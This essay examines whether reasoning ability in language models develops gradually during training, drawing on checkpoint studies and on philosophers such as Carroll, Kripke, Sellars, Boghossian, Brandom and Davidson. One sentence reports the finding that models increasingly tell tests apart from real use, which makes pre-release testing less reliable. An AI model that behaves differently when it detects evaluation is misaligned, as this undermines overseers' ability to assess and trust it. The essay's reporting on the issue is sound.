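# Whether reasoning competence in learning systems emerges gradually from training

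## The question and the background it needs

Reasoning competence is a stable ability to draw conclusions from premises, and to judge whether premises support a conclusion, on both familiar and new subject matter. A neural network lacks this ability when training starts, because its internal settings are random numbers. By the end of training, many networks can draw a wide range of valid conclusions. Researchers dispute whether the ability develops gradually or in jumps. They also dispute whether the networks come to grasp what makes an inference good or memorise a large stock of patterns.

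Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested language models at successive points in training on simple tasks, such as "If it rains, the ground gets wet. It rains. Is the ground wet?" Early in training, a model does no better than chance on such questions, but if it learns the task, it later answers them correctly.

Several changes in the model could turn a wrong answer into a right one. It may have learned that such a question calls for "yes" or "no", or it may simply have come to favour "yes". It may be ignoring the "if" and answering from the association between rain and wet ground, which is common in written text. Or it may have learned to apply modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", or something equivalent. Liu and colleagues also use a second wording of the item, in which they ask whether the conclusion follows. That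 question is about the inference rather than the ground, and a model could plausibly learn to answer one wording correctly before the other.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together determine what the network does with an input. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

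Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and ___". The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If the next token was in fact "sugar", the model's error on that token is

error = −log p("sugar")

With natural logarithms, a model that gave "sugar" a probability of 0.5 has an error of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of 4.6. The loss is the average of this error over many tokens, and training reduces it.

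The usual method of reducing it is gradient descent. For each weight w, an algorithm calculates how much the loss L would change if that weight changed slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η sets the size of the step. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe the calculation as finding how much of the error is due to each weight. Training repeats the step many times. No part of the procedure refers to logic, so if a model learns any reasoning from predicting text, it does so because that reasoning helps with the prediction.

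*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, which comes first and takes weeks or months, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. The result is a base model. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing training on a narrower task or smaller body of data. In fine-tuning on human preferences, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This is one form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. In another form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward depends on checking whether an output, such as a sum or a piece of code, is correct.

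After training, the weights normally do not change while people use the model. The UT Austin slides stress that a prompt changes the computation only for a single call. So if a better prompt turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model has not learned anything lasting from it.

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Thomas (2026), in *How an LLM becomes more coherent as we train it*, saved 57 of them over two days while training a model with 163 million weights on about 3.2 billion tokens, about one every 56 million tokens. He prompted each one with the same words, "Every effort moves you". The untrained network's continuation included "esoteric Suns 1896ricia enormous". Running the same test on every checkpoint and plotting the scores against training time gives a learning curve.

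Loss usually falls smoothly during training, but this does not mean that everything else improves smoothly. Trott explains that loss is an average over many kinds of context, so a model might learn grammar in one period and word meanings in another without either being visible in the total. Liu and colleagues likewise note that loss can fall smoothly while separate skills appear suddenly.

### Behaviour, mechanism and status

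"Did it change by degrees?" runs three questions together, and evidence about one of them often passes for an answer to another.

Whether reasoning competence emerges gradually can be divided into three questions. The behavioural question is whether the share of correct answers climbs steadily from checkpoint to checkpoint or stays at chance and then rises sharply. (How to measure steadiness is a separate problem.) The mechanistic question is whether the internal computation that produces the answers comes together piece by piece or all at once. The third question is about status, and it is whether a system can be partly a competent reasoner or must either qualify or not. A learning curve can't settle this last question by itself, because the answer depends on what counts as competent reasoning.

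The answers can differ for the same model, as a hypothetical example shows. The model is tested on 100 questions. In half of them the conclusion follows, as in the rain case. In the other half it does not, as in "If it rains, the ground gets wet. The ground is wet. Must it have rained?" The correct answer there is "no", because a sprinkler could have wet the ground. At step 10,000 of training, the model answers "yes" to everything and scores 50. Between steps 10,000 and 11,000, it forms a circuit, a group of connected units that computes the right answer whatever the subject. But the model's earlier tendency to answer "yes" still overrides the circuit on most of the questions where the answer is "no". That tendency then weakens steadily, so the score rises by ten points every 10,000 steps and reaches 100 at step 60,000.

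The behaviour improved gradually, while the circuit behind the right answers appeared in one narrow window. At step 30,000, the model scored 70. Someone who thinks the complete circuit is enough will call it a competent reasoner with a bad habit, someone who requires a stable ability will say it is not yet competent, and a third person will say it is partly competent. They can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the model's status as a reasoner. One could also fairly object that the fading habit is part of the mechanism, in which case the mechanism kept changing gradually up to step 60,000. Anyone who claims a mechanism formed suddenly therefore has to specify which mechanism they mean.

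Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss work by Nanda and colleagues on networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The networks had already formed a general circuit for the sums while memorised answers still held down their score on unseen sums, and this interference ended only when further training had removed the memorised answers. A score could also jump without any sudden change inside the model. Support for the right answer might grow slowly, with the model's answer changing only when that support overtakes the support for the wrong one.

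Researchers can track both a model's behaviour and its internal mechanisms during training. Trott and a co-author studied how small models learn to separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models began to do this fairly abruptly, at around training step 1,000. In the smallest model, certain attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) began to pick up the deciding word, such as "marinated", at about the same time. Timing alone does not prove that the heads caused the improvement, so the researchers disabled them at each checkpoint. Performance fell except at the early checkpoints, where the model had not yet learned to separate the senses. Some of the ability remained, especially in larger models, where the functions of other heads overlapped with those of the disabled ones.

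### Competence and performance

The invented model at step 30,000 is like a student who knows the material but panics in the exam. Linguists have had a distinction for such cases since 1965, when Chomsky separated competence from performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance as the speaker's actual use of language, where memory limits, distractions and slips of the tongue interfere.

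The same goes for reasoning. A competent reasoner may give a wrong answer when tired or when the question is badly worded. Someone who cannot reason can get about half of yes-or-no questions right by tossing a coin. Liu and colleagues' set has only 12 items of the rain type, and a coin-tosser would get ten or more out of 12 yes-or-no questions right about one time in fifty.

Millière and Rathkopf think the distinction between competence and performance carries over to machines, even though machines do not get tired or panic. Their definitions avoid the word "knowledge". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In place of fatigue, they speak of auxiliary factors, which are things outside the ability in question that lower the score. They take an example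 from Hu and Frank, who compared two ways of testing a model's grammar. One is to ask the model which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities often gave better results, apparently because judging a sentence is an extra task on top of knowing the grammar. Having to answer at once can also lower the score, since a model that fails under that condition may succeed when it can write out intermediate steps.

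*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that if models have a competence at all, the natural place to look for it is in their probabilities, and that prompted answers are performance. The paper grants that the usefulness of this distinction for AI is disputed. On the rain question, an early checkpoint might reply with a stray fragment of text and score zero while already giving "yes" a higher probability than "no". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same possibility for base models on false-belief tests, which ask what a character with a mistaken belief will do. A sudden rise in the learning curve would then show when the model learned the answer format, perhaps long after it had learned the inference.

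If every failure can be blamed on some auxiliary factor, no failure can count against competence. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute that shows how hard it can be to tell an auxiliary factor from part of the competence itself. Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat average human scores on letter puzzles (if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?). Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool. The dispute therefore depends on whether counting is part of the ability to reason by analogy or an auxiliary factor.

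Millière and Rathkopf call a task demand auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. This definition fits the grammar case better than the shuffled puzzle, since anyone who solves the puzzle has to keep track of places in the alphabet somehow. They advise looking inside the model where possible, and treating both successes and failures as evidence that later findings can overturn. This seems right, since a curve of test scores records performance, and a claim about competence needs more evidence, at least from tests with new content and varied wording. Even those tests would leave open whether the model follows the rule or only conforms to it, producing what the rule requires for some other reason.

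### What depends on the answer

A model that scores 70 on a 100-question test may have learned the whole procedure, but something interferes with it on 30 questions. Or it may have learned a shortcut that happens to fit 70 of the questions. The score is the same either way, but the shortcut works on unfamiliar problems only where they resemble the old ones. Anyone deciding how far to rely on a model outside the range of its tests therefore needs to know which it has learned. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called the abilities of leading systems "jagged" because the systems excel at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. They added that testing before release has become less reliable, since models more often distinguish a test from real use.

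Forecasting depends on the answer too. If reasoning improves steadily during training, a developer can roughly predict from a half-trained model what the finished one will do. If it improves in jumps, a model whose score is flat halfway through may still improve sharply later. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, report that developers can predict a model's final loss reasonably well from its size and computing budget. Recent work has extended such predictions to some benchmarks, but they say that predicting capabilities in general is still an open problem.

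Biderman and colleagues argue more broadly that nobody can fully explain a finished model without its training history. Most researchers study the final weights to find out why a model gave a particular output for a given input. Biderman and colleagues want to know why the model developed the behaviour, and they treat any one set of weights as a snapshot of a process. On their account, progress would show in a growing ability to predict a property of a model before training ends, to intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably yields the property. They add that these abilities are signs of understanding but do not amount to it, since a curve fitted to past runs can predict well without explaining anything.

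Their best example concerns selective neurons, units that respond to one class of output, such as pictures of dogs. These neurons once seemed a promising way to understand how networks work. Leavitt and Morcos then found that they harm performance, which was puzzling until Ranadive and colleagues identified them as a leftover from early training. The training history explained why the neurons existed, but researchers did not need it to discover the harm. Reasoning is probably similar, in that the finished weights alone can show a good deal about what a circuit does, but explaining why it exists requires looking at the training run. The case for studying training is even stronger for gradualness, because whether an ability emerged gradually is a fact about its past that the final checkpoint cannot reveal.

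Biderman and colleagues answer several objections to seeking a theory of training. To engineers who say that experiment and benchmarks are enough, they reply that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. To sceptics who think that training is too complex or too random for theory, they point to thermodynamics and genetics, where statistical laws describe highly random processes. They agree with people working on safety that short-term fixes for current harms are often necessary, but argue that many failures recur because nobody dealt with the cause. These replies don't prove that a theory of how reasoning develops is within reach, though past success in predicting loss suggests that parts of training are predictable.

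Researchers need checkpoints to study how reasoning develops during training, which limits the models they can use. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), systematic study became possible because of public suites such as Pythia, a family of models with open training data and saved checkpoints. Liu and colleagues tested models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of the most advanced systems generally publish little about how they train them. Most of the detailed evidence on how reasoning develops therefore comes from small and mid-sized open models.

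## What it is to grasp a standard of inference

Checkpoints can show what a model answers at each stage of training, but whether it has grasped a rule of inference also depends on what it means to grasp one. A rule, or standard, of inference is a norm, such as modus ponens, that determines which conclusions a set of premises supports. A system conforms to the rule if it gives the answer the rule requires, whatever the cause of that answer. It follows the rule if it gives the answer because the rule requires it. Philosophers mostly agree about what conforming is, but they disagree about what "because" means in the definition of following.

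### Conforming and following

A model that answers "yes" to everything conforms to modus ponens on every question where the rule applies. To detect this, a tester also needs to ask about affirming the consequent, an invalid argument that resembles modus ponens. It infers "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q", as when someone reasons that if it rained the ground is wet, and the ground is wet, so it rained. Both arguments take a conditional and one half of it as premises and conclude the other half. A model that says "yes" whenever it finds these pieces together will get the valid argument right and the fallacy wrong.

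Testing both forms rules out that heuristic, or learned shortcut, but not others. A model might answer "yes" whenever the second sentence repeats the words after "if". This works for the rain arguments but fails on "It rains only if there are clouds. There are clouds. Is it raining?", where the words after "if" reappear but the conclusion doesn't follow. A tester can keep adding harder wordings, and a model that passes them all conforms to the rule over a wider range, but on most accounts this doesn't settle whether it follows the rule.

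Janović and Babič (2026), in *Use Theory of Meaning and Generative AI*, distinguish explicit, implicit and apparent rule following. An explicit follower knows that the rule is the right one and applies it. An implicit follower really follows the rule without knowing that it does. An apparent follower only behaves as if it were following the rule, as the Earth "follows" the law of gravity when it orbits the Sun. Few people could state modus ponens, so explicit following can't be the test of ordinary reasoning. The dispute about language models is whether they follow rules of inference implicitly, like a person who reasons well without having heard of logic, or only apparently, like the Earth in its orbit.

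### Carroll's regress

It is tempting to think that following modus ponens means accepting the rule as true and then applying it. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a short dialogue of 1895, showed what goes wrong with this. Achilles has a step from Euclid in his notebook, which in plainer wording runs:

(A) If two things each equal a third, they equal one another.
(B) Two sides of a certain triangle each equal a third line.
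(Z) Those two sides equal one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept Z, and it challenges Achilles to force it to by logic. What it lacks, they agree, is a further statement:

(C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts C when Achilles asks it to, but still doesn't accept Z, because it has not yet accepted D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It then accepts D, but needs E, which says that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

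C was supposed to justify the step from A and B to Z. But once Achilles writes C down, it becomes another premise, and getting to Z from three premises takes the same kind of step as getting there from two. Replacing C with a general statement of modus ponens would not help, since the Tortoise would still have to apply that statement to this case. At some point a reasoner has to go from premises to conclusion without another premise to justify the step. Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something".

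If that is right, grasping a rule is fundamentally a practical ability, which makes it more plausible that training could produce it. Stating modus ponens in a prompt gives a model one more line of text, much like a line in Achilles's notebook. Gradient descent instead changes the weights, and so changes what the model does with any premises it receives. The training procedure never refers to logic, but this is not in itself an objection, because stating the logic could never have been enough.

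The regress shows only that some transitions must happen without a premise behind them. A knee-jerk also happens without one, so something else has to separate the transitions that are inferences from those that aren't.

### Quus

If grasp is an ability to go on correctly, there must also be something that makes it an ability to apply one rule rather than another. Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function, quus, that matches addition on everything this person has done so far:

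x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

The person is now asked for 68 + 57. The answer is 125 if they have always meant plus by "+", and 5 if they have meant quus. Every sum they have done so far fits both meanings. Recalling a lesson, such as "count the two heaps together", doesn't help, because the same doubt applies to what the person meant by "count". Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about the person makes 125 the right answer, given what they meant.

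Modus ponens has the same kind of rival, a rule that leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" in any text of up to a million words, and to "not Q" in anything longer. If every training text is shorter than that, the data fit both rules equally. Loss depends only on the training examples, so two functions that give the same outputs on all of them have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. Which one the model ends up computing depends on other things, such as its architecture, its starting weights and the path that gradient descent takes.

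Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply quus to models that write proofs. Their example is a model for which 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on the 1389th line of a proof, where it is 5. They assume that a model can't follow rules, and use the example to raise a problem about trust. However long the model's record of correct proofs, it may have picked up a concept that departs from the mathematicians' at the next step.

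An obvious objection is that all this is also true of human mathematicians. Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows such deviance to be rare among them and easy to correct. Models, they say, already respond in strange and arbitrary ways. This is a fair reason for caution about the systems they had seen, but it is an empirical reason and weakens as the record improves. If experience of other people can justify trust in them, a long and varied record should also give some reason to trust a machine. Researchers can also examine a network's internals, as they did with the circuits for modular addition, to find out how it treats sums that nobody has tried.

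This suggests the dispositional reply to Kripke, that the person means plus because they would answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, whether or not anyone ever asks. A neural network seems to suit this reply even better than a person does, since its weights fix a probability for every possible next token after every input it can take, and anyone with a copy can run it again.

Kripke raised several objections to the view that dispositions fix what a person means by "plus". Dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in, but addition covers all numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry means addition and gets it wrong, but if dispositions fixed meaning, they would be correctly computing some other function. His deepest objection is that dispositions determine only what someone will answer, not what they should answer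 given what they mean by "plus".

A defender of the dispositional view can say that the dispositions that count are those a person would have under ideal conditions, with unlimited memory and no slips. Kripke thought this begs the question. Nobody knows what a person with an unlimited brain would say, and stipulating that they would give the sums assumes that they mean plus. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence also appeals to ideal conditions and faces the same difficulty, because a tester must already know which ability is under test to discount an obstacle as independent of it.

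Kripke also discussed machines. A calculator that prints 5 for 68 + 57 has malfunctioned only because its designer meant it to add. Nothing in the metal and wiring distinguishes a broken adding machine from a working quadding machine. Nobody wrote the function that a trained network computes, so the designer's intention is a much vaguer guide to what counts as a malfunction.

Correct answers alone, however many, can't establish which rule produced them. This doesn't show that models in particular lack a grasp of rules, because Kripke's argument, if it works, applies to people as well.

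### Sellars and the trainers

Somebody else sets the standard of correctness for Kripke's calculator. In the 1950s, Wilfrid Sellars had already given other people a central part in his account of how children learn language. As Janović and Babič present it, he was trying to avoid a regress of his own. If speakers obeyed the rules of a language by understanding them and intending to comply, they would need an earlier language in which to state those rules. If speakers merely conformed to the rules, their talk would be like the dance of bees, which happens to realise a complex pattern.

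Sellars's middle category is pattern-governed behaviour. Adults who know the rules encourage a child to respond to one pattern with another, such as going from "It has been raining" to "The streets are wet", and discourage other responses. The child need not know any rule, but its moves are no accident. It makes them because the adults trained it to, and the adults chose those moves because they fit the pattern. Later the child learns to criticise moves, including its own, and can then treat the rule as a rule.

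In later work Sellars separated norms about how a thing ought to be from norms about what someone ought to do. Clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, but the duty to make sure they do belongs to whoever looks after the clock, not to the clock itself. A child who has just begun to talk is in a similar position. Its inferences ought to go a certain way, and for the time being its parents are responsible for making sure they do.

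Janović and Babič think a chatbot's behaviour is plainly pattern-governed, with the learning algorithm taking the community's role. This conclusion seems premature for pretraining. Gradient descent trains the model to assign a higher probability to whatever comes next in the text. If an essay in the training data affirms the consequent, the model lowers its loss by predicting the fallacy. Most of the people who wrote the text could reason well enough, and their habits shape the data, but none of them was selecting the model's responses for validity.

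Fine-tuning on human preferences is closer to what Sellars described, because a rater can mark an answer down for containing a fallacy. RLVR is in between, because someone who knows the standard writes the program that checks the answers, but a program that checks only the final answer also rewards lucky guesses and bad arguments with true conclusions. On Sellars's account, then, two models could draw the same inferences but differ in status, because people who knew the rule had shaped one and the other had learned its habits from text.

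Janović and Babič are less sure that such a model follows rules even implicitly. They draw on Paul Horwich, who explains the meaning of words through regularities in their use. Horwich suggested that a rule follower corrects itself when its first inclination departs from the rule, though he doubted that such self-correction was necessary for following a rule. Janović and Babič add that a chatbot revises its output only when a user prompts it to. This claim is too strong for models that write out intermediate steps, since a later step can revise an earlier one without a new prompt. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a revision comes from detecting an error.

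### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

On Sellars's account, a learner can make inferential moves before it has any view of them. Paul Boghossian thinks such a move would not yet be an inference. *What is inference?* (Boghossian 2012) gives the example of someone who wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained the streets are wet, concludes that they are wet and chooses shoes accordingly. Boghossian thinks this is an inference only if the person takes the premises to support the conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. Philosophers call this the taking condition.

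*Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian, 2018) describes a depressive in the style of Woody Allen who, whenever he thinks that he is having fun, goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The second thought depends on the content of the first, but he hasn't inferred it, because the fun is not his reason for believing in the suffering. A model that goes from rain to wet ground because the two often occur together in text might also be associating them without inferring one from the other.

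Carroll's regress threatens the taking condition in two ways. If a thinker infers that the premises support the conclusion, that inference needs a taking of its own. And if the taking is a general thought about what follows from what, applying it to the case seems to be another inference. Boghossian answers the first threat by saying that basic takings come from intuition, a vivid impression that whenever such premises are true the conclusion must be true too. He answers the second with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right. The intention is general, but the player acts on it without working anything out. Boghossian says the taking is tacit in quick everyday inference, like the steps for unlocking a phone once the user no longer thinks about them.

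The tennis player example goes a long way toward treating grasp as a practical ability. If a general state can guide a person's thinking without further inference, a trained network could in principle contain a state that does the same. Boghossian nevertheless excludes machines. He argues that thinkers are responsible for their inferences, in the sense of inference that matters to the theory of knowledge, and that nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning. But how people treat machines does not settle what happens inside them. His case for including children is rather thin by comparison. They understand "so" early, and adults tell them not to jump to conclusions. Language models also use "so" fluently, but hardly anyone would include them on that basis.

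Others doubt the taking condition itself. In *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, Smithies argues that it can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference, and that an account of inference doesn't need it. Like Boghossian, Broome (2012) prefers to explain reasoning as rule following, but he observed that Boghossian was not satisfied with any analysis of rule following he could find.

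The condition at least suggests what to look for in a model. A taking state would have to show up when someone asks whether the conclusion follows (Liu and colleagues' second wording) and also help cause the model to draw the conclusion. Researchers could try to find the internal components behind the answer to "Does it follow?", disable them, and see whether the model still concludes that the ground is wet. If it did so as readily as before, its judgements about support would not be helping to cause the conclusion. If it stopped, that would be some evidence of a taking, though not of responsibility.

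### Commitments before others

Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas, explains grasp of a rule in terms of speakers' obligations to one another. A speaker who asserts something undertakes a commitment. Others may ask for reasons, hold the speaker to whatever follows from the claim, and withdraw the speaker's entitlement to it if the reasons fail. Each participant keeps track of the others' commitments. On this view, part of grasping modus ponens is treating anyone, including oneself, who asserts "if P then Q" and "P" as committed to "Q".

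Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, concludes that no amount of capability would give a language model this standing, because people are the ones who challenge its outputs and bear the consequences of relying on them. He writes that the criterion is a matter of position, so no behaviour could satisfy it. He leaves open whether future institutions might give an artificial system such a position. If he is right about what grasp requires, it could not emerge from training, and a model could acquire it suddenly, with no change to its weights, if an institution began to hold it to account.

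This view seems to tie grasp too closely to how others treat the reasoner. A person whom everyone stopped taking seriously would lose standing without reasoning any worse. A follower of Brandom could answer that this person learned to reason as a full participant and keeps what they learned. But then what they keep doesn't depend on their current standing, and we can ask whether training could produce it.

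Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, offers a version that researchers could test. He distinguishes norm conformance, acting in line with norms, from norm participation, treating norms as reasons that one can offer, request and dispute. If someone calls a leopard a tiger, a participant can point out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots, and the speaker can accept or contest the correction. Children have many such exchanges. Schlangen cites Golinkoff's finding that about half of the attempts at communication by children aged 12 to 18 months led to some kind of repair, in which speaker and listener sort out a misunderstanding. In 2022 he judged that language systems only conformed, because developers optimised them for accuracy. But a model could learn to answer a challenge by appealing to a rule, and a tester could check this with modus ponens by objecting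 to both valid and invalid steps.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, view models more favorably than Fenoglio does. Brandom explains meaning through norms of use before he says anything about minds, so they think his theory can apply to language models without settling whether models have intentions. They regard human feedback as one way norms enter. Feedback does subject the model to norms, but Brandom also requires the model to hold others to them.

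### Hofweber and colleagues on what a state is for

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask which models are subject to norms of rationality, specifically coherence norms such as the norm against believing both p and not-p. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break norms that apply to them, whereas a toaster is arational because the norms don't apply to it.

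1. Coherence norms of this kind govern beliefs, so a system without beliefs is not subject to them.
2. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. A false belief is defective just because it is false.
3. The internal states of a purely pretrained model are correct to the extent that they help it match the probabilities of tokens in its training text.
4. So falsehood alone is no defect in such a state, and the state is not a belief.
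5. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers. Truth can then become part of the standard for the model's states, and they can be beliefs.
6. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so a model with beliefs ought not to hold them.

They conclude that purely pretrained models are in general arational, and that models fine-tuned for truthfulness are subject to the norms whether or not they meet them.

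A comparison with imagining supports the second step. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen, whereas someone who only imagines it has not. Hofweber and colleagues grant for the sake of argument that a pretrained model represents the world. They argue that their third step still holds, because an inaccurate but simple picture of the world might predict the text best and would then serve its purpose.

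They extend the argument to strength of belief. Their measure of a model's credence, or degree of belief, uses the probabilities of its replies to "Is it the case that p?":

credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If a model gives a total probability of 0.3 to replies like "yes", 0.1 to replies like "no" and the rest to evasions, its credence in p is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. Coherence requires the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues use a theorem by James Joyce to show why a system that aims at truth should care about coherence. The theorem concerns the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so a lower score is closer to the truth. Suppose a model has credence 0.7 in p and 0.6 in not-p. Its score is 0.45 if p is true and 0.65 if p is false. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 score lower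 in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever the facts are.

Inference requires more than coherence. Coherence requires someone who believes "if P then Q", "P" and "not Q" to give up at least one of these beliefs, but it doesn't determine which. A system might also track what follows from what without believing the premises or conclusions. Carroll's Tortoise mentions a reader who accepts that Z follows from A and B but accepts neither A nor B, and Wright (2012) pressed Boghossian to distinguish inference in general from coming to a conclusion. So even if purely pretrained models have no beliefs, they might still be able to draw or assess conclusions by their support from premises.

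The third step is the doubtful one, because it infers what makes a state of the model correct from what training optimised. Natural selection shaped human brains for reproductive success, but a false belief that helps its owner reproduce is still defective as a belief. Hofweber and colleagues make the same point about the chef, whose false belief is both useful and defective, but for the pretrained model they take usefulness to determine whether a state is correct.

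They could reply that selection gave some human states the function of tracking truth because those states helped by tracking truth. Similarly, the heart has the function of pumping blood, although selection favoured it for its effect on reproduction. But the same may be true of a pretrained model. If a state lowers the loss by correctly representing whether it rained in a story, that could be its function, and the state would fail at it when it represented the rain incorrectly.

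A strict reading of the step also causes trouble for fine-tuning. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback rewards what raters believe to be true. If the objective alone fixed the standard, a fine-tuned model's states would therefore be judged by whether they matched the raters' opinions. They also allow that a model trained only on true text might have beliefs if its makers chose the text for being true. Two models could then have identical training data and weights, but only one would have beliefs, because the other's makers had collected true text by luck. On that view, inspecting a checkpoint could not reveal whether the norms apply to it.

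It may be better to look for the standard in how the model uses a state, specifically whether it relies on the state to answer different questions and whether it discards the state when other information conflicts with it. The training objective would then help explain how the state arose without determining what counts as an error in it.

This also affects a difficulty Hofweber and colleagues raise about testing. Suppose that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness gives inconsistent answers. It may be breaking the norm of coherence, or it may be doing what pretraining required, which was to fit text by people who contradict one another. Hofweber and colleagues treat these as two conflicting norms, and propose separating them by training models on text of known coherence. If the training objective doesn't determine the standard of inference, pretraining on incoherent text causes the inconsistency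 but doesn't justify it. Similarly, a child who grows up among people who contradict each other may pick up contradictory beliefs, which are still mistaken even if the upbringing explains them.

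## Whether a standard can be grasped by degrees

Sellars, Boghossian and Brandom each describe what it is to have grasped a rule of inference, but they leave open what to call a learner who is still learning it.

Gradient descent changes a network's weights in small steps, so in one sense a network learns everything gradually. Whether what it learns comes in degrees is a separate question. Water on a stove warms gradually, but it boils only at about 100°C, and water at 60°C is not partly boiling. A man who loses his hair gradually over twenty years is somewhat bald for much of that time, and no single hair makes the difference between bald and not bald. Of the two results, only baldness comes in degrees. A sudden process can also produce a graded result, since a barber can make someone half bald within a minute.

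Grasp of modus ponens may have a sharp threshold, as boiling does. In that case, some checkpoint is the first to have it, even if its weights hardly differ from those of the checkpoint before. Grasp may instead be vague, like baldness, so that early checkpoints clearly lack it and late ones may clearly have it, but no checkpoint is the first. The difference between having it and lacking it would still be real, just as some men are definitely bald and others definitely are not.

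### The argument from holism

Holism about the mind is the view that thoughts depend on one another for being the thoughts they are. Applied to learning, it suggests an argument:

1. To grasp one standard of inference, a thinker must grasp many related ones.
2. Training changes a system a little at a time.
3. So no single change gives the system its grasp of a standard.

The first premise is plausible for modus ponens. Someone who grasps the rule can also tell it from affirming the consequent, doesn't confuse "if" with "and", and sees that accepting the premises while denying the conclusion is a mistake. A person with none of these abilities has only a habit triggered by the word "if".

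Davidson argues in *The emergence of thought* that beliefs "do not come one at a time". To believe that you are seeing a cat, you have to know what a cat is and what seeing is, and you have to recognise that you might be wrong. Mice are very good at telling cats from trees, but Davidson denies that they have the concept of a cat, because having it includes understanding what it would be to mistake something else for a cat. Beliefs also need desires, since the two together explain what a creature does. He concludes that beliefs, desires, concepts and the idea of error must all emerge together.

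It may seem to follow that grasp arrives all at once. An arch shows how that could happen. A mason lays its stones one by one on a wooden frame, because none stays up without the others, and the arch can stand on its own only once the last stone is in.

But the premises are also compatible with no such moment. Suppose a learner's hold on each of ten related standards has a strength between 0 and 1. Holism rules out a strength of 1 for modus ponens and 0 for the other nine, but it allows all ten to rise together from 0.1 to 0.5 to 0.9. To show that there must be a leap, the argument needs the further premise that a weakly held standard gives no support at all to its neighbours. That is true of half an arch, but the dispute is about whether it is true of standards of inference.

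### Davidson's missing vocabulary

Davidson holds that every child passes from a stage without thought to a stage with it. We can describe the earlier stage in terms of nerves and movements, and the later one in terms of beliefs and reasons, but he thinks we have no suitable words for what comes between. If a mouse had vocal cords, someone could train it to say "cheese", but the word would mean nothing to the mouse. Infants first utter words in much the same way, and Davidson thinks any attempt to describe what is going on in their heads then will fail. He suspects this difficulty may be impossible to overcome.

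This could be a fact about minds or only about our descriptions of them. People who had only the words "hot" and "cold" would struggle to describe lukewarm water, but the water would still be lukewarm. *Davidson's Challenge*, a set of lecture notes on the origins of mind, treats the problem as more than a shortage of terms. The notes reject a simple picture on which a person either knows that there is a spider behind the book or doesn't, and either can or can't act for that reason, with the two always going together. In some cases the link between knowing and acting breaks down. The notes still treat this as a problem with our concepts, since they call for new ones.

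Davidson could answer that the comparison with lukewarm water assumes a definite intermediate state. If a belief's identity depends on its place among other beliefs, then when half of those others are missing, there may be no fact about which belief it is. In that case, inventing a word would not help, because there would be no definite state for it to name.

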